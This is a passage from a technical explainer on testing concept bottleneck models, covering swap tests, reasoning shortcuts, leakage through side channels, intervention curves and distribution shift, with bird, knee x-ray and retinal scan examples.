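3. Combine each detector with the rules of all the other models, without any retraining, and measure the accuracy again (the swapped accuracy). Five models give 20 such combinations.
4. Subtract the swapped accuracy from the matched accuracy. A large drop means that the rules relied on something peculiar to their own detectors.
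5. Compare each detector's readings with the concept labels. If a detector does badly with every rule, including its own, it may simply be a poor detector.

They tried the test on drawings of coloured shapes, using ten concepts, such as "red", "circle" and "small", and five possible answers. They trained the models jointly and varied $\lambda$, the weight on the concept labels.

| Weight on concept labels ($\lambda$) | Matched accuracy | Swapped accuracy | Readings that agree with the labels | Accuracy of the rule given the true labels |
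|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% | 23.3% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% | 33.8% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |

The matched accuracy is nearly perfect in every row, so it does not distinguish the three sets of models. In the top row, the swapped accuracy is about what guessing among five answers would give. The detectors in that row also agreed with the labels less than 60% of the time, which is worse than always answering "no", since each drawing shows only four of the ten concepts. In effect, each model had learned its own ten symbols, and the human names were attached to them arbitrarily.

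On the CUB birds, with full weight on the concept labels, swapping lowered accuracy by only 0.49 percentage points, from 70.7% to 70.2%. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also checked whether the rules depended only on how many concepts were present. They shuffled the concepts, so that a rule received, for example, the leg colour in place of the wing colour. Accuracy fell to about 0.5%, which is chance for 200 species, so the rules did depend on which concepts were present.

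A small drop in the swap test doesn't rule out a shortcut that all the detectors share, such as inferring the tail's colour from the head. This is a real possibility with the bird detectors, since those of Raman and colleagues failed the covering test on the same dataset. Testers need the covering test as well as the swap test, which is good at finding private codes but can miss shared shortcuts.

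### Reasoning shortcuts

Sometimes the developer writes the rule in advance and trains the detector only on the final answers. This avoids having to label the concepts, but the detector can then learn the wrong concepts even when the final answers are all correct. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) gave an early systematic analysis of the problem in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*.

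*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), a later introduction, gives the example of a car with the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian". Suppose one detector has learned the two concepts correctly and another has swapped them.

| In the scene | Readings of the correct detector | Readings of the exchanged detector | The car's decision with either |
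|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Neither | Go |
| Red light only | Red light | Pedestrian | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | Pedestrian | Red light | Stop |
| Both | Both | Both | Stop |

The decisions are the same in every possible scene, so no amount of training data of this kind would favour the correct detector. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces such shortcuts to symmetries in the rule. Here, the rule treats the two concepts alike.

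The exchange doesn't harm the decisions while the rule stays the same, but it makes the explanations false. If the car stopped for a pedestrian and a passenger asked why, the explanation would be a red light. The exchange becomes dangerous when someone reuses the detector with a different rule. For example, if the new rule lets an ambulance pass red lights in an emergency, the exchanged detector would let it drive on when there is a pedestrian in the road.

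Shortcuts can also merge concepts. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) considers a model that must determine whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd or even. The model could read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1 and still get every answer right.

The swap test wouldn't reveal any of this, because every model has the same fixed rule and each detector works with it. Marconato and colleagues propose comparing the readings of several detectors, since disagreement suggests that training didn't determine what the concepts mean. The most direct check is to measure each concept against a reference standard. A few labelled scenes with a pedestrian and no red light would expose the exchanged detector. Reasoning shortcuts are therefore a strong objection to trusting a detector just because the final answers are right, but a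 much weaker one if the detector has passed tests on each concept separately.

Developers can also prevent many shortcuts during training. They can label some concepts, although in the worst case they would have to label examples of every combination. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses only one labelled image of each digit to settle which digit is which. Developers can also add a constraint that treats the confused concepts differently, for example that a red and a green light can't both be on.

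Another option is to train on several tasks at once. Suppose a detector trained on the sum of two digits misreads a 4 and a 5 as 3 and 6, which also add up to 9. Training on the product as well rules this out, because 3 times 6 is 18, not 20. The detector could still swap 4 and 5, since their order affects neither the sum nor the product. Marconato and colleagues report that none of the four remedies that researchers had evaluated, including concept labels, prevented every shortcut on real dashcam images.

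### Reducing leakage and what it costs

Independent training stops the rule from learning a private code, because the rule never trains on the detector's readings. The readings may still contain the extra information, but the rule hasn't been trained to treat 0.81 and 0.83 very differently. With a weight of 2, they would contribute 1.62 and 1.66 points. In the models of Koh and colleagues, independent training reduced accuracy only slightly on the knee task and by about four percentage points on the bird task.

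Hard readings remove the code in the sparrow example, since 0.81 and 0.83 both become "yes". Parisini and colleagues found leakage scores close to zero for independently trained models with hard readings on every dataset they tried. But a yes or no can still carry up to one bit about the label. For example, a detector that answered "yes" for every Savannah sparrow and "no" for every Le Conte's, whatever their chests looked like, would leak the species through its mistakes.

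A long list of hard readings can also be informative even when the concepts are meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues made 100 random concepts by dividing the space of possible images in two at arbitrary places, and used them to tell odd digits from even ones. Soft readings of these concepts gave an accuracy of 92.4%, and hard readings gave 78.3%. Short lists, such as the six concepts in the sparrow model of Bogani and colleagues, can carry less of this unintended information.

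Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tried a remedy that keeps joint training and soft readings. They trained each detector with five rules at once and hid a random fifth of the readings from each rule, so that a code useful to only one rule would bring little benefit. On the coloured shapes, this raised the swapped accuracy from 26% to 49% with $\lambda$ at 0.1, but the accuracy reached only 27% with $\lambda$ at 0.01. On the birds, the accuracy with matched parts rose from 70.7% to 71.4%, but fell to 69.2% when they also penalised the rules for relying on unreliable concepts. Putting more weight on the concept labels worked far better than adding rules, at least on the shapes, where it did not reduce accuracy.

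Some of the accuracy lost to these remedies never came from the concepts. Parisini and colleagues advise developers to first train several kinds of rule, from simple to complex, on the true concept labels. The best result estimates how accurate a model can be using only the listed concepts. For the birds, it was 100% with the full list of species-level labels and 83.6% after they removed a large part of the list. If a model does clearly better than its concepts allow, it must be getting information from somewhere else. If even the most flexible rule is less accurate than the task requires, the developer needs more concepts or a different kind of model.

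## What concept interventions show about the downstream reasoning

Even if a detector reports every concept correctly, the final prediction may depend on something else. A model with a side channel could detect a striped chest and a white throat but predict the species from the shape of the tail. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that a downstream rule can exploit leaked information even when the detector is faithful to its concepts, and that a detector can be unfaithful without any leakage. Researchers usually check the downstream rule with concept interventions, in which they correct the detector's readings and see whether the final predictions improve.

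A model hardly needs this check if its rule is readable and receives only hard readings, because anyone can work out the rule's response to a correction by reading it. In the sparrow example, "striped chest" has a weight of 2, so changing it from no to yes adds 2 points. An experiment would add nothing to what we know about the rule, but it would still measure how much the detector's mistakes reduce accuracy. Interventions reveal more about the reasoning when the rule is a neural network, has thousands of weights, or receives soft readings or a side channel.

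### How testers draw an intervention curve

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a set of test images and measure the accuracy of its final predictions.
2. In every image, replace the reading for one concept with the value in the reference labels, rerun the rule and measure accuracy again.
3. Correct another concept as well, and continue until every reading has its reference value.
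4. Plot accuracy against the number of corrected concepts.

The left end of the curve is the model's normal accuracy. If the model has no side channel, the right end depends only on the rule, because by then none of the detector's readings are left.

Testers also have to choose the order in which to correct concepts. For the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues corrected each concept by itself on a separate set of images, ranked the concepts by how much this helped, and used that ranking for every test x-ray. For the birds, they corrected concepts in random order. Ten concepts can be corrected in more than 3.6 million orders. Accuracy is the same for every order before the first correction and after the last, but it can differ a lot in between.

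The sparrow rule, with its weights of 2 for the chest, 1 for the throat and −2 for the eyebrow, shows why. Suppose a Savannah sparrow has all three traits, but the detector misses the chest stripes and the eyebrow. The two mistakes cancel out, so the score is still 1 and the answer is right.

| Readings corrected | Chest first | Eyebrow first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, Savannah | 1, Savannah |
| One | 3, Savannah | −1, Le Conte's |
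| Both | 1, Savannah | 1, Savannah |

If a birdwatcher corrects the eyebrow concept first, the model's answer changes from right to wrong, even though the correction is accurate. This happens even though the model has no side channel and its rule works exactly as intended.

A dip in the middle of a curve is therefore ambiguous. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) calls interventions an operational test of faithfulness and takes falling accuracy to mean that the model was using leaked information, which the correction destroyed. Parisini and colleagues also hold that poor results always indicate leakage, while good results don't rule it out. Their score uses only the right end of the curve, where every reading is correct and mistakes can no longer cancel out. Low accuracy there is much better evidence of leakage than a dip earlier in the curve.

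### The first results

On the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues found that correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 grades to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independently trained model did best, although it had been slightly worse than the others before any correction. Unlike the others, it had learned its rule from true concept labels, so the corrected readings matched the inputs it was trained on.

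For comparison, a joint model trained with a hundredth of the usual weight on the concept labels had slightly higher error when given the true concepts. Its learned concepts matched the human ones less well, so its rule worked less well on the true values than on its own predicted values.

Koh and colleagues also replaced the knee model's rule, a small neural network, with a linear one. Accuracy before any correction stayed about the same, but corrections helped less, and they could not explain why. A linear rule may be unable to represent how radiologists combine the ten concepts, in which case it would make mistakes even with perfect readings. The same corrections can therefore help two models by quite different amounts, even when the models' concepts and predictions are equally accurate.

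On the bird images, Koh and colleagues corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, because anyone who can see the wing can judge them all at once. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after several groups of corrections. Some of these models pass raw scores to the rule, and these have no natural value for "yes", so Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "yes" and the 5th for "no". A joint model that passed on probabilities responded better to corrections, though it was less accurate before them.

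The bird results also depend on the species-level labels, which together nearly identify the species. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) tested a model without a side channel on these labels and on the original labels for individual photographs. Correcting every concept raised accuracy from 75% to 99% with the species-level labels but lowered it from 47% to 37% with the original ones. The original labels are noisy, and the detector's readings may carry cues to the species that those labels lack, so the drop could come from bad labels, leakage or both.

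An intervention changes a value inside the model without changing the patient. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the "swelling" reading could then improve the predicted grade, even though reducing the swelling would not affect the arthritis. A rising curve therefore shows that the model uses the concept, but not that the concept causes the outcome. The experiments also take their corrections from stored labels, so they don't show how well people would choose which concepts to correct or how accurately they would correct them.

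### What a perfect curve can miss

A rising curve is good evidence that the final prediction responds to the concepts, usually in the right direction. Faithful reasoning also requires that the prediction depend on nothing the explanation omits, and a curve can look perfect even when this condition fails.

Suppose a model sorts knee x-rays into "severe" and "not severe". It tells its users that an x-ray is severe if it shows both a bone spur ($a$) and a narrowed joint ($b$). In fact the rule computes

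$$2a + 2b + 6r - 3$$

and answers "severe" if the result is above zero. The readings $a$ and $b$ are 0 or 1. The number $r$ comes through a hidden side channel and is 1 if the x-ray has a label from the surgical ward printed in the corner.

| Bone spur ($a$) | Narrowed joint ($b$) | Score when $r=0$ | Score when $r=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

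Without the ward label, the model works as explained. With it, the answer is always "severe", and neither concept matters.

Now suppose a tester draws an intervention curve with 1,000 x-rays. The surgical ward supplied 100 of them, all from patients who have both signs and severe arthritis. Of the other 900, 200 show both signs and are severe, and 700 are not severe. The detector's mistakes cause 90 wrong answers, all among the 900. Accuracy starts at 91% and reaches 100% once the tester corrects both readings. Then the ward sends an x-ray of a healthy knee. The model answers "severe", and the answer stays the same even when a radiologist confirms that there is no spur and no narrowing.

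The tester missed this because the concept values for the ward's x-rays were already correct. Deliberately wrong values would have revealed more. If the tester had set "bone spur" to 0 in all 300 severe x-rays, the answer would have changed in 200 and stayed the same in the 100 from the ward.

### Keeping the concepts and changing the image

If the explanation is complete, the same concepts must lead to the same answer, whatever else is in the image. Write $c$ for a list of concept values and $r(x)$ for anything else that reaches the rule from image $x$. Then for every list $c$ and every pair of images $x$ and $x'$,

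$$f(c, r(x)) = f(c, r(x')).$$

The fixed-concepts test, mentioned earlier as a way to find side channels, checks this equation. The tester sets every concept reading to a chosen value and compares the predictions for different images. An ordinary intervention does not check the equation, because it keeps the image and changes the concepts.

In the knee example, the tester could set both concepts to 0 and compare an ordinary x-ray with one from the ward. The scores are −3 and 3, so this one pair proves that the explanation is incomplete.

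No number of matching pairs can prove that it is complete. A tenth of the x-rays come from the ward, so 18% of random pairs would include exactly one of them. If only one x-ray in 1,000 had the label, about 0.2% of pairs would include exactly one labeled x-ray, and a tester who tried 300 pairs would have a 55% chance of finding nothing. It therefore helps to deliberately vary whatever might plausibly act as a shortcut, such as printed marks, backgrounds and scanner types.

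The fixed-concepts test cannot detect information hidden inside the readings. In the earlier example of leakage, the model used the rule (1000 × reading − 820) to tell the species apart by tiny differences in the "brown wings" reading. If a tester forces the reading to 1, the score is 180 for every photograph, so the prediction never changes. An ordinary intervention, which sets the reading to its correct value, does reveal the leakage. Every bird in that example has brown wings, so the correct value is always 1 and the model calls every bird a Savannah sparrow. If the two species are equally common, its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

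Correcting a concept reading erases any other information the model stored in it, so the intervention curve can reveal that the information was there. Information that reaches the output by another path survives the correction, and detecting it requires the fixed-concepts test. Parisini and colleagues describe a medical example of the first kind. A model recommends cancer treatment from concepts that describe a biopsy, such as how aggressive the tumour looks, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. During training, the model may learn to store an estimate of this in its "tumour grade" reading. A doctor who corrects the grade also erases the estimate, so the recommendation may change for a reason unrelated to the grade.

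Concept embedding models avoid this kind of damage. For each concept, the network computes two lists of numbers from the image, one to stand for "present" and one for "absent". It blends them according to the probability $p$ that the concept is present:

$$p \times \text{present list} + (1-p) \times \text{absent list}.$$

Setting $p$ to 1 selects the "present" list, but that list still comes from the image and can contain much more than the concept. Parisini and colleagues warn that among such models, those with more leakage may even do better under intervention. The extra information also remains when an image is unlike the training data, which is why *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) found these models less accurate on noisy photographs even when every concept was corrected.

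### Side channels that pass the usual test

Zabounidis and colleagues ran experiments close to the fixed-concepts test. They built bird models whose rule receives the named concepts and a side channel of up to 64 unnamed numbers. They changed one input at a time, either replacing all the concept readings with those from another randomly chosen photograph or randomising the side channel. The table gives the accuracy with species-level labels.

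| Model | Normal use | True concepts | Concepts from another photograph | Randomised side channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No side channel | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
| Ordinary side channel | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| Side channel with correlations removed | 79% | 96% | 60% | 22% |
| Side channel with a penalty on shared information | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |

The model with an ordinary side channel passes the usual test, since giving it the true concepts raises its accuracy by 14 points. But it still names the species correctly 75% of the time when its concepts describe a different bird. It uses the concepts mainly when they agree with the side channel.

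In one of the models in the last two rows, Zabounidis and colleagues removed linear correlations among the numbers that reach the rule. In the other, they penalised the mutual information between the concepts and the side channel. Both models are 96% accurate with true concepts, so their intervention curves would end at the same score. When they are given another bird's concepts, one is still 60% accurate and the other 19%.

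The result of randomising the side channel is harder to interpret. The rule receives a combination of concepts and unnamed numbers that did not occur in training, and part of the fall to 4% may come from this conflict. The same doubt does not apply to the 75%, because conflicting inputs should lower accuracy, and here they hardly did.

When Zabounidis and colleagues used the labels for individual photographs, the ordinary side-channel model scored 76% in normal use, 77% with the true concepts and 74% with another bird's concepts. They concluded that the model had learned to ignore its noisy concepts. An intervention curve reveals this extreme case because the curve is almost flat.

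*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) introduces the Sidechannel Independence Score, the share of test images for which a model gives the same answer whether or not its side channel has access to the image. To remove that access, Debot and Marra average the model's predictions over side-channel values from the training images. They also warn that a model can respond well to interventions even when its side channel carries a lot of information about the answer.

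This score is easy to understand, but it can miss rare dependence on the side channel. In the knee example it would be 100%. Averaging a healthy knee's side channel over all the x-rays leaves the answer at "not severe", because only a tenth of the values lead to "severe". The ward's x-rays all show both signs and get "severe" either way. If the tester instead gave each x-ray another x-ray's side channel, about 70 of the 700 healthy or mild knees would change to "severe". Swapping individual values is a stricter test because it creates combinations that averaging hides.

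Debot and Marra tested several designs on photographs of celebrities and on a task of adding two handwritten digits. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, even when the named concepts were enough for the task and the rule was flexible enough to use them. A penalty for disagreement between the two runs reduced this reliance. In one linear rule that predicts whether a celebrity looks young, the penalty moved the largest weights from unnamed numbers to concepts such as grey hair. Accuracy was 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. The penalty also made the models respond more to corrections.

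The digit task shows when this remedy reduces accuracy. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two concepts can express this, but the side channel can compute "the first without the second" and "the second without the first", and a linear rule then only has to add them. On the digit task, linear rules were accurate when they depended on the side channel and inaccurate when they didn't. The rule looks simple in the accurate models because the side channel, an opaque network, does the difficult part of the reasoning.

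### The case for benign leakage

Because lists of concepts are usually incomplete, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that developers should control where leaked information goes rather than try to eliminate leakage.

The proposed target is benign leakage. What the rule receives for each concept $i$ consists of a part $\bar C_i$, which an intervention replaces, and a remainder $R_i$, which it leaves unchanged. In a hybrid model, $\bar C_i$ is the named reading and $R_i$ is the set of unnamed numbers, which all the concepts share. $X$ is the image, $Y$ the label, $C$ the true concepts, $R$ all the remainders and $\hat C$ everything the rule receives. The subscript $-i$ means "all except $i$". Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions.

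**Sufficiency:**

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C).$$

Given the true concepts, the remainders add as much information about the label as the whole image would.

**Localisation:**

$$I(Y; \bar C_i \mid R_i, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i}).$$

The replaceable part for a concept must add as much information about the label, given the rule's other inputs, as the true concept adds given the other true concepts. A side channel containing the species name would be sufficient to predict the label, but it would fail this condition because the "striped chest" reading would add nothing.

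Localisation is hard to enforce directly. For sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a penalty to training,

$$L_{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}, r(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big),$$

which is the average penalty for wrong final answers when every concept has its true value and the side channel works normally. Under certain assumptions, minimising it is equivalent to achieving sufficiency. Espinosa Zarlenga's hypothesis is that localisation then tends to follow, because networks favour simple solutions. If the true concepts always arrive in the same places, it is simpler for the network to read them there than to encode them again elsewhere.

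The main experiment uses the CUB bird dataset with only 22 of its 112 concepts. The non-leaky comparison is an independently trained model without a side channel. The hybrid model has the same 22 concepts plus 500 unnamed numbers, and is trained with a heavy weight on $L_{\text{int}}$.

| | Non-leaky model | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Species right, before any correction | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Average AUC of the concept readings | 0.939 | 0.937 |

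The hybrid is far more accurate, detects the concepts about equally well, and has a better intervention curve. Without the extra penalty, large hybrids barely responded to corrections on this short list of concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the linear rules of the hybrid and non-leaky models. For each species, the two rules shared an average of 4.31 of their five largest weights. Two non-leaky models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, and a hybrid trained without the penalty shared only 2.01 with the non-leaky model. By the usual measures, the hybrid trained with the penalty therefore looks as interpretable as the non-leaky model. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that critics who call it less interpretable need to define the term in a way that evidence could refute.

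In another experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga took an opaque network, picked 22 units near its output and trained it with $L_{\text{int}}$. The training overwrote those units with true concept values when calculating $L_{\text{int}}$, but never penalised them for failing to match the concepts. Afterwards, entering true concepts into those units made the network more accurate. Without intervention, the units also predicted the corresponding concepts to some extent, with an average AUC of 0.81.

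### Two ways to read the hybrid's success

These experiments establish that a model can receive 500 unnamed numbers and still make good use of a correction, so leakage does not always spoil interventions. But the correction has to leave the extra information in place. Espinosa Zarlenga used the same penalty to train joint models without side channels on a set of animal photographs with only 9 of 85 concepts. These models started out more accurate than the non-leaky model, then lost accuracy as corrections overwrote the readings that held the leaked information.

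The same results show that a model can pass the intervention test while relying on much more than its concepts. With several concepts corrected, the hybrid is more accurate than the non-leaky model is with all of them corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that this suggests leakage, which *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures as how far a model's accuracy exceeds what the true concepts alone allow.

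Although the top weights are similar, the unnamed inputs could still contribute more to a species' total than the named ones. Five weights of 2 on yes-or-no readings can add at most 10 points. Five hundred weights of 0.05 on unnamed inputs would add 25 points if those inputs average 1, yet none of those weights would appear among the top five. A fairer comparison would add up the contributions from named and unnamed inputs separately for each photograph.

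The two interpretations are compatible because they concern different questions. An expert's corrections help the hybrid, but its design prevents the concepts from explaining the prediction, since a user who sees all 22 concept readings and their weights still can't work out the answer. The fixed-concepts test provides the refutable criterion that Espinosa Zarlenga asks for. In this specific sense, a model is less interpretable the more often its prediction changes while its concepts stay fixed.

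Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a non-leaky model with an incomplete concept list can't fully explain its predictions either. The second argument confuses explaining the model's prediction with explaining the bird's species. Twenty-two concepts may not be enough to explain why a bird is a Savannah sparrow, but they do explain why the non-leaky model gave that answer, even when it was wrong. Someone who needs to challenge a decision may want that complete explanation, even if the model is less accurate. A birdwatcher who just wants the name will prefer the hybrid, which is right far more often.

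### Models that have practised for the test

Many models with good intervention curves were trained with interventions. Training for concept embedding models usually replaces each concept reading with its true value a quarter of the time, and training for probabilistic concept bottleneck models does so half the time. Zabounidis and colleagues trained their rules on true concepts throughout. Espinosa Zarlenga penalized models for wrong answers when every concept was corrected, and chose the weight of that penalty by its effect on the intervention curve for a separate set of photographs.

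This is sensible if the goal is a model that accepts corrections, but it makes the curve weaker evidence about how the model reasons without them. The opaque network shows how much a model's response to corrections can differ from its normal reasoning. It learned to use true concept values in 22 of its units, although nobody had required those units to report the concepts in normal use. A flexible rule could even learn to treat corrected readings differently from the detector's own, since corrected readings are exactly 0 or 1 and the detector's usually fall in between.

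Training with a fully corrected list doesn't prepare a model for partial corrections either. Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, proved that the two conditions for benign leakage don't guarantee that corrections help. In cases they constructed, localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely, yet correcting the concept increases the expected error by any chosen amount. The conditions describe what information reaches the rule, but the harm comes from how the rule combines it. Espinosa Zarlenga had already conceded that a model's response to corrections also depends on its rule.

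Suppose a model predicts an arthritis grade as 1, plus 1 for a bone spur, plus a number from the side channel. The detector tends to miss spurs in blurred x-rays, so the side channel has learned to add 1 for blurred x-rays that otherwise look arthritic. For a patient with a missed spur, the model predicts 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, which is the correct grade. If a radiologist then corrects the spur reading, the side channel still adds 1, and the prediction rises to 3.

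Verghese and colleagues looked for cases where corrections harmed hybrid models of the CUB birds, meaning that the average penalty for wrong answers was higher than with no corrections. They made 80 lists of 50 concepts, trained models on each list, and tried correcting the concepts in 512 random orders.

| Training | Change in penalty after all corrections | Average worst increase along the way | Orders with a harmful step |
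|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for interventions | +0.0198 | – | – |
| Penalty with all concepts corrected | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% |
| The same, plus a penalty for each harmful correction | – | 0.0004 | 51.4% |

Training with all the concepts corrected made the full set of corrections helpful, but in 91.2% of the correction orders, the model still did worse at some point than it had before any intervention. These drops in performance were small, about a quarter of the harm that full correction did to models not trained for interventions. Harm was more common when the list of concepts left out more of what the task needed. Adding a penalty for each harmful correction reduced harm further and left species accuracy at about 78%.

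Where the harm occurs on the curve matters because users rarely correct 50 concepts. A birdwatcher may stop after fixing two or three, in the part of the curve that the model was not trained on. Verghese and colleagues' remedy trains the model on corrections made in random order, but they note that people may use a different order, such as starting with the reading that looks most doubtful. A tester should therefore draw the curve for the orders that users are likely to follow and report its lowest point as well as its end point.

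## When the inputs differ from the test data

Tests of a concept detector show how often it is wrong on inputs like those in the test. Because nobody can follow how the detector recognises a concept, nobody can predict which other inputs it will get wrong. The maker of a mercury thermometer, by contrast, can state that it stops working at about −39 °C, where mercury freezes, without testing it at that temperature. This difference is the practical side of Duede's objection to treating networks as instruments.

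A detector in use will eventually receive inputs that differ from its test data. Hospitals, for example, replace scanners, update software and admit patients with other diseases. A distribution shift is any difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those its developers used to train or test it. Sensitivity and specificity can stay the same if only the prevalence of a concept changes, but they can change if the images themselves do.

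### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Suppose two networks learn to detect fluid in the retina from optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which use reflected light to show the retina in cross-section. Fluid appears in these scans as dark pockets. On the scanner that supplied the training data, the pockets also look smooth, while the surrounding tissue looks grainy. One network learns to detect darkness and the other smoothness. Both find 95% of the fluid in the test scans, because every pocket there is dark and smooth. Then the hospital buys a scanner that makes everything look grainy. The network that detects darkness still works, but the one that detects smoothness misses most of the fluid.

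*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) examines the underspecification that Duede warns about. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. Developers often treat these models as equivalent, and which one they get may depend on the random numbers that set the network's starting weights. Google Research's summary of the work, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, adds that dealing with better-known problems, such as badly chosen training data, isn't enough to prevent underspecification.

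In *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis*, Chutani and Yalavarthy (2026) found large differences between training runs. They trained a small network to recognise retinal diseases, using a collection of about 84,000 OCT scans, and tested it on scans from a hospital in Tehran that used the same type of scanner. Five runs with different random seeds averaged 65 out of 100, plus or minus 8.7, on a measure that gives more weight to finding disease than to avoiding false alarms. Chutani and Yalavarthy attribute the variation mainly to the difficulty of the task. Underspecification would also produce this variation if the five runs did about equally well on scans from the original hospitals.

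The researchers reduced the variation by showing the network several copies of each scan during training, with random changes in graininess, and penalising it for processing the copies differently. The average score in Tehran rose to 72.5, plus or minus 2.1. This kind of training would discourage a fluid detector from relying on smoothness, but only because the developers guessed that graininess might change.

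Testers can also look for such problems with stress tests, which use inputs that differ from the training data in ways they choose. A few hundred scans from a grainier scanner would distinguish the two fluid detectors. The result applies only to the networks tested, though. If the developer retrains the better one from a new starting point, it may reach the same score on the original scans but fail the stress test.

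### Retinal scans from other eyes and other machines

Ong, Struyven and colleagues (2026), in *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, describe a model that outlines the choroid, a layer of blood vessels behind the retina. Its developers had trained and validated it on normal eyes, where it was very accurate. Its performance fell significantly when Ong and colleagues used it on eyes with age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss in older people. In one eye, part of the retina's pigment layer had lifted away from the tissue beneath, and the model outlined the raised area as if it were choroid. After they fine-tuned the model on newly annotated scans of diseased eyes, its outline of the choroid in that eye closely matched the human one.

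The original validation was sound for healthy eyes. But to stay within those limits, a doctor has to know that an eye is healthy before using the model, and finding that out is often the reason for the scan. A specialist could see the mistake in the outline, but not in a reading such as "thickened choroid: 0.9".

Much smaller changes can also cause errors. Ong and colleagues exported a single scan in three file formats, which changed the pixels slightly. A segmentation model outlined the retina correctly in one version but left gaps in another. In the third, it missed the back surface of the gel that fills the eye.

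A new scanner, however, may reduce accuracy only slightly. Mukherjee, De Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of Deep Learning–Based Automatic Retinal Layer Segmentation Algorithms*, trained two networks, U-Net and DeepLabV3, to trace the layers of the retina on scans from a Spectralis scanner. They then tested both, without adjustment, on scans from another company's Cirrus scanner. The table shows the average error in eyes with intermediate AMD, in pixels of about 3.9 micrometres each.

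| Boundary and network | Spectralis scans | Cirrus scans |
|---|---|---|
| Inner surface of the retina, U-Net | 0.73 | 1.98 |
| Inner surface of the retina, DeepLabV3 | 0.61 | 2.18 |
| Pigment layer, U-Net | 1.72 | 3.56 |
| Pigment layer, DeepLabV3 | 1.31 | 2.99 |

Mukherjee and colleagues consider the Cirrus results clinically useful. An error of two pixels is about 8 micrometres, and the retina is roughly 250 micrometres thick. But the errors in the table are two to four times as large on the second scanner. Errors that large may not matter for estimating retinal thickness, but they could hide a small change between two visits.

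Some of the extra error may come from the reference standard, because different people, using different software, drew the boundaries for the two scanners. The two people who annotated the Cirrus scans of these eyes typically differed by 4.4 pixels on the pigment layer, so the networks' errors there are hard to distinguish from human disagreement. On the inner surface, the annotators differed by only 0.45 pixels, which is too little to explain an error of two pixels. The estimates are also rough, since only 28 Cirrus scans had human annotations.

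People can't judge how serious a shift is for a network by how different the images look. A change of scanner that anyone can see in the images did limited harm to one pair of networks, while a barely visible change of file format broke another model's outline.

An older system shows how developers can repair a detector after its inputs change. De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018), in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, built a system from two networks. One turns a noisy OCT scan into several possible maps of the tissue, and the other uses only those maps to suggest a diagnosis and how urgently the patient needs a specialist. The system made many more referral errors on scans from a second type of scanner, but the errors fell sharply after they retrained only the mapping network for that scanner.

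This worked because a new scanner changes how fluid looks in the scan but not what "fluid" means on the map. Similarly, the developer of a concept bottleneck model could recalibrate or replace the "bone spur" detector for a new x-ray machine and keep the decision rule.

However, the readings must mean the same thing before and after the repair. If the old detector and the rule share a private code, as in the swap test on coloured shapes, a new detector won't use it. De Fauw and colleagues' second network was also opaque, so their result supports repairing a detector separately but isn't evidence about readable rules.

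### When correcting every concept isn't enough

A user can sometimes make up for a detector's failure by correcting its readings. For example, a birdwatcher may still see a bird's stripes in a photograph that is too noisy for the detector. But if the model has a side channel, the noise can also affect the prediction through that channel, even after the user corrects the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

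For example, suppose a positive score means "Savannah" and a negative score means "Le Conte's". On ordinary photographs, the side channel adds between −1 and 1 to the score. A birdwatcher corrects every concept in a noisy photograph, and the concepts contribute 3 points, which would be enough for "Savannah" with any ordinary side-channel value. But the noise produces a side-channel value of −6, which never occurred in training. The total is −3, so the model answers "Le Conte's" even though every concept is right.

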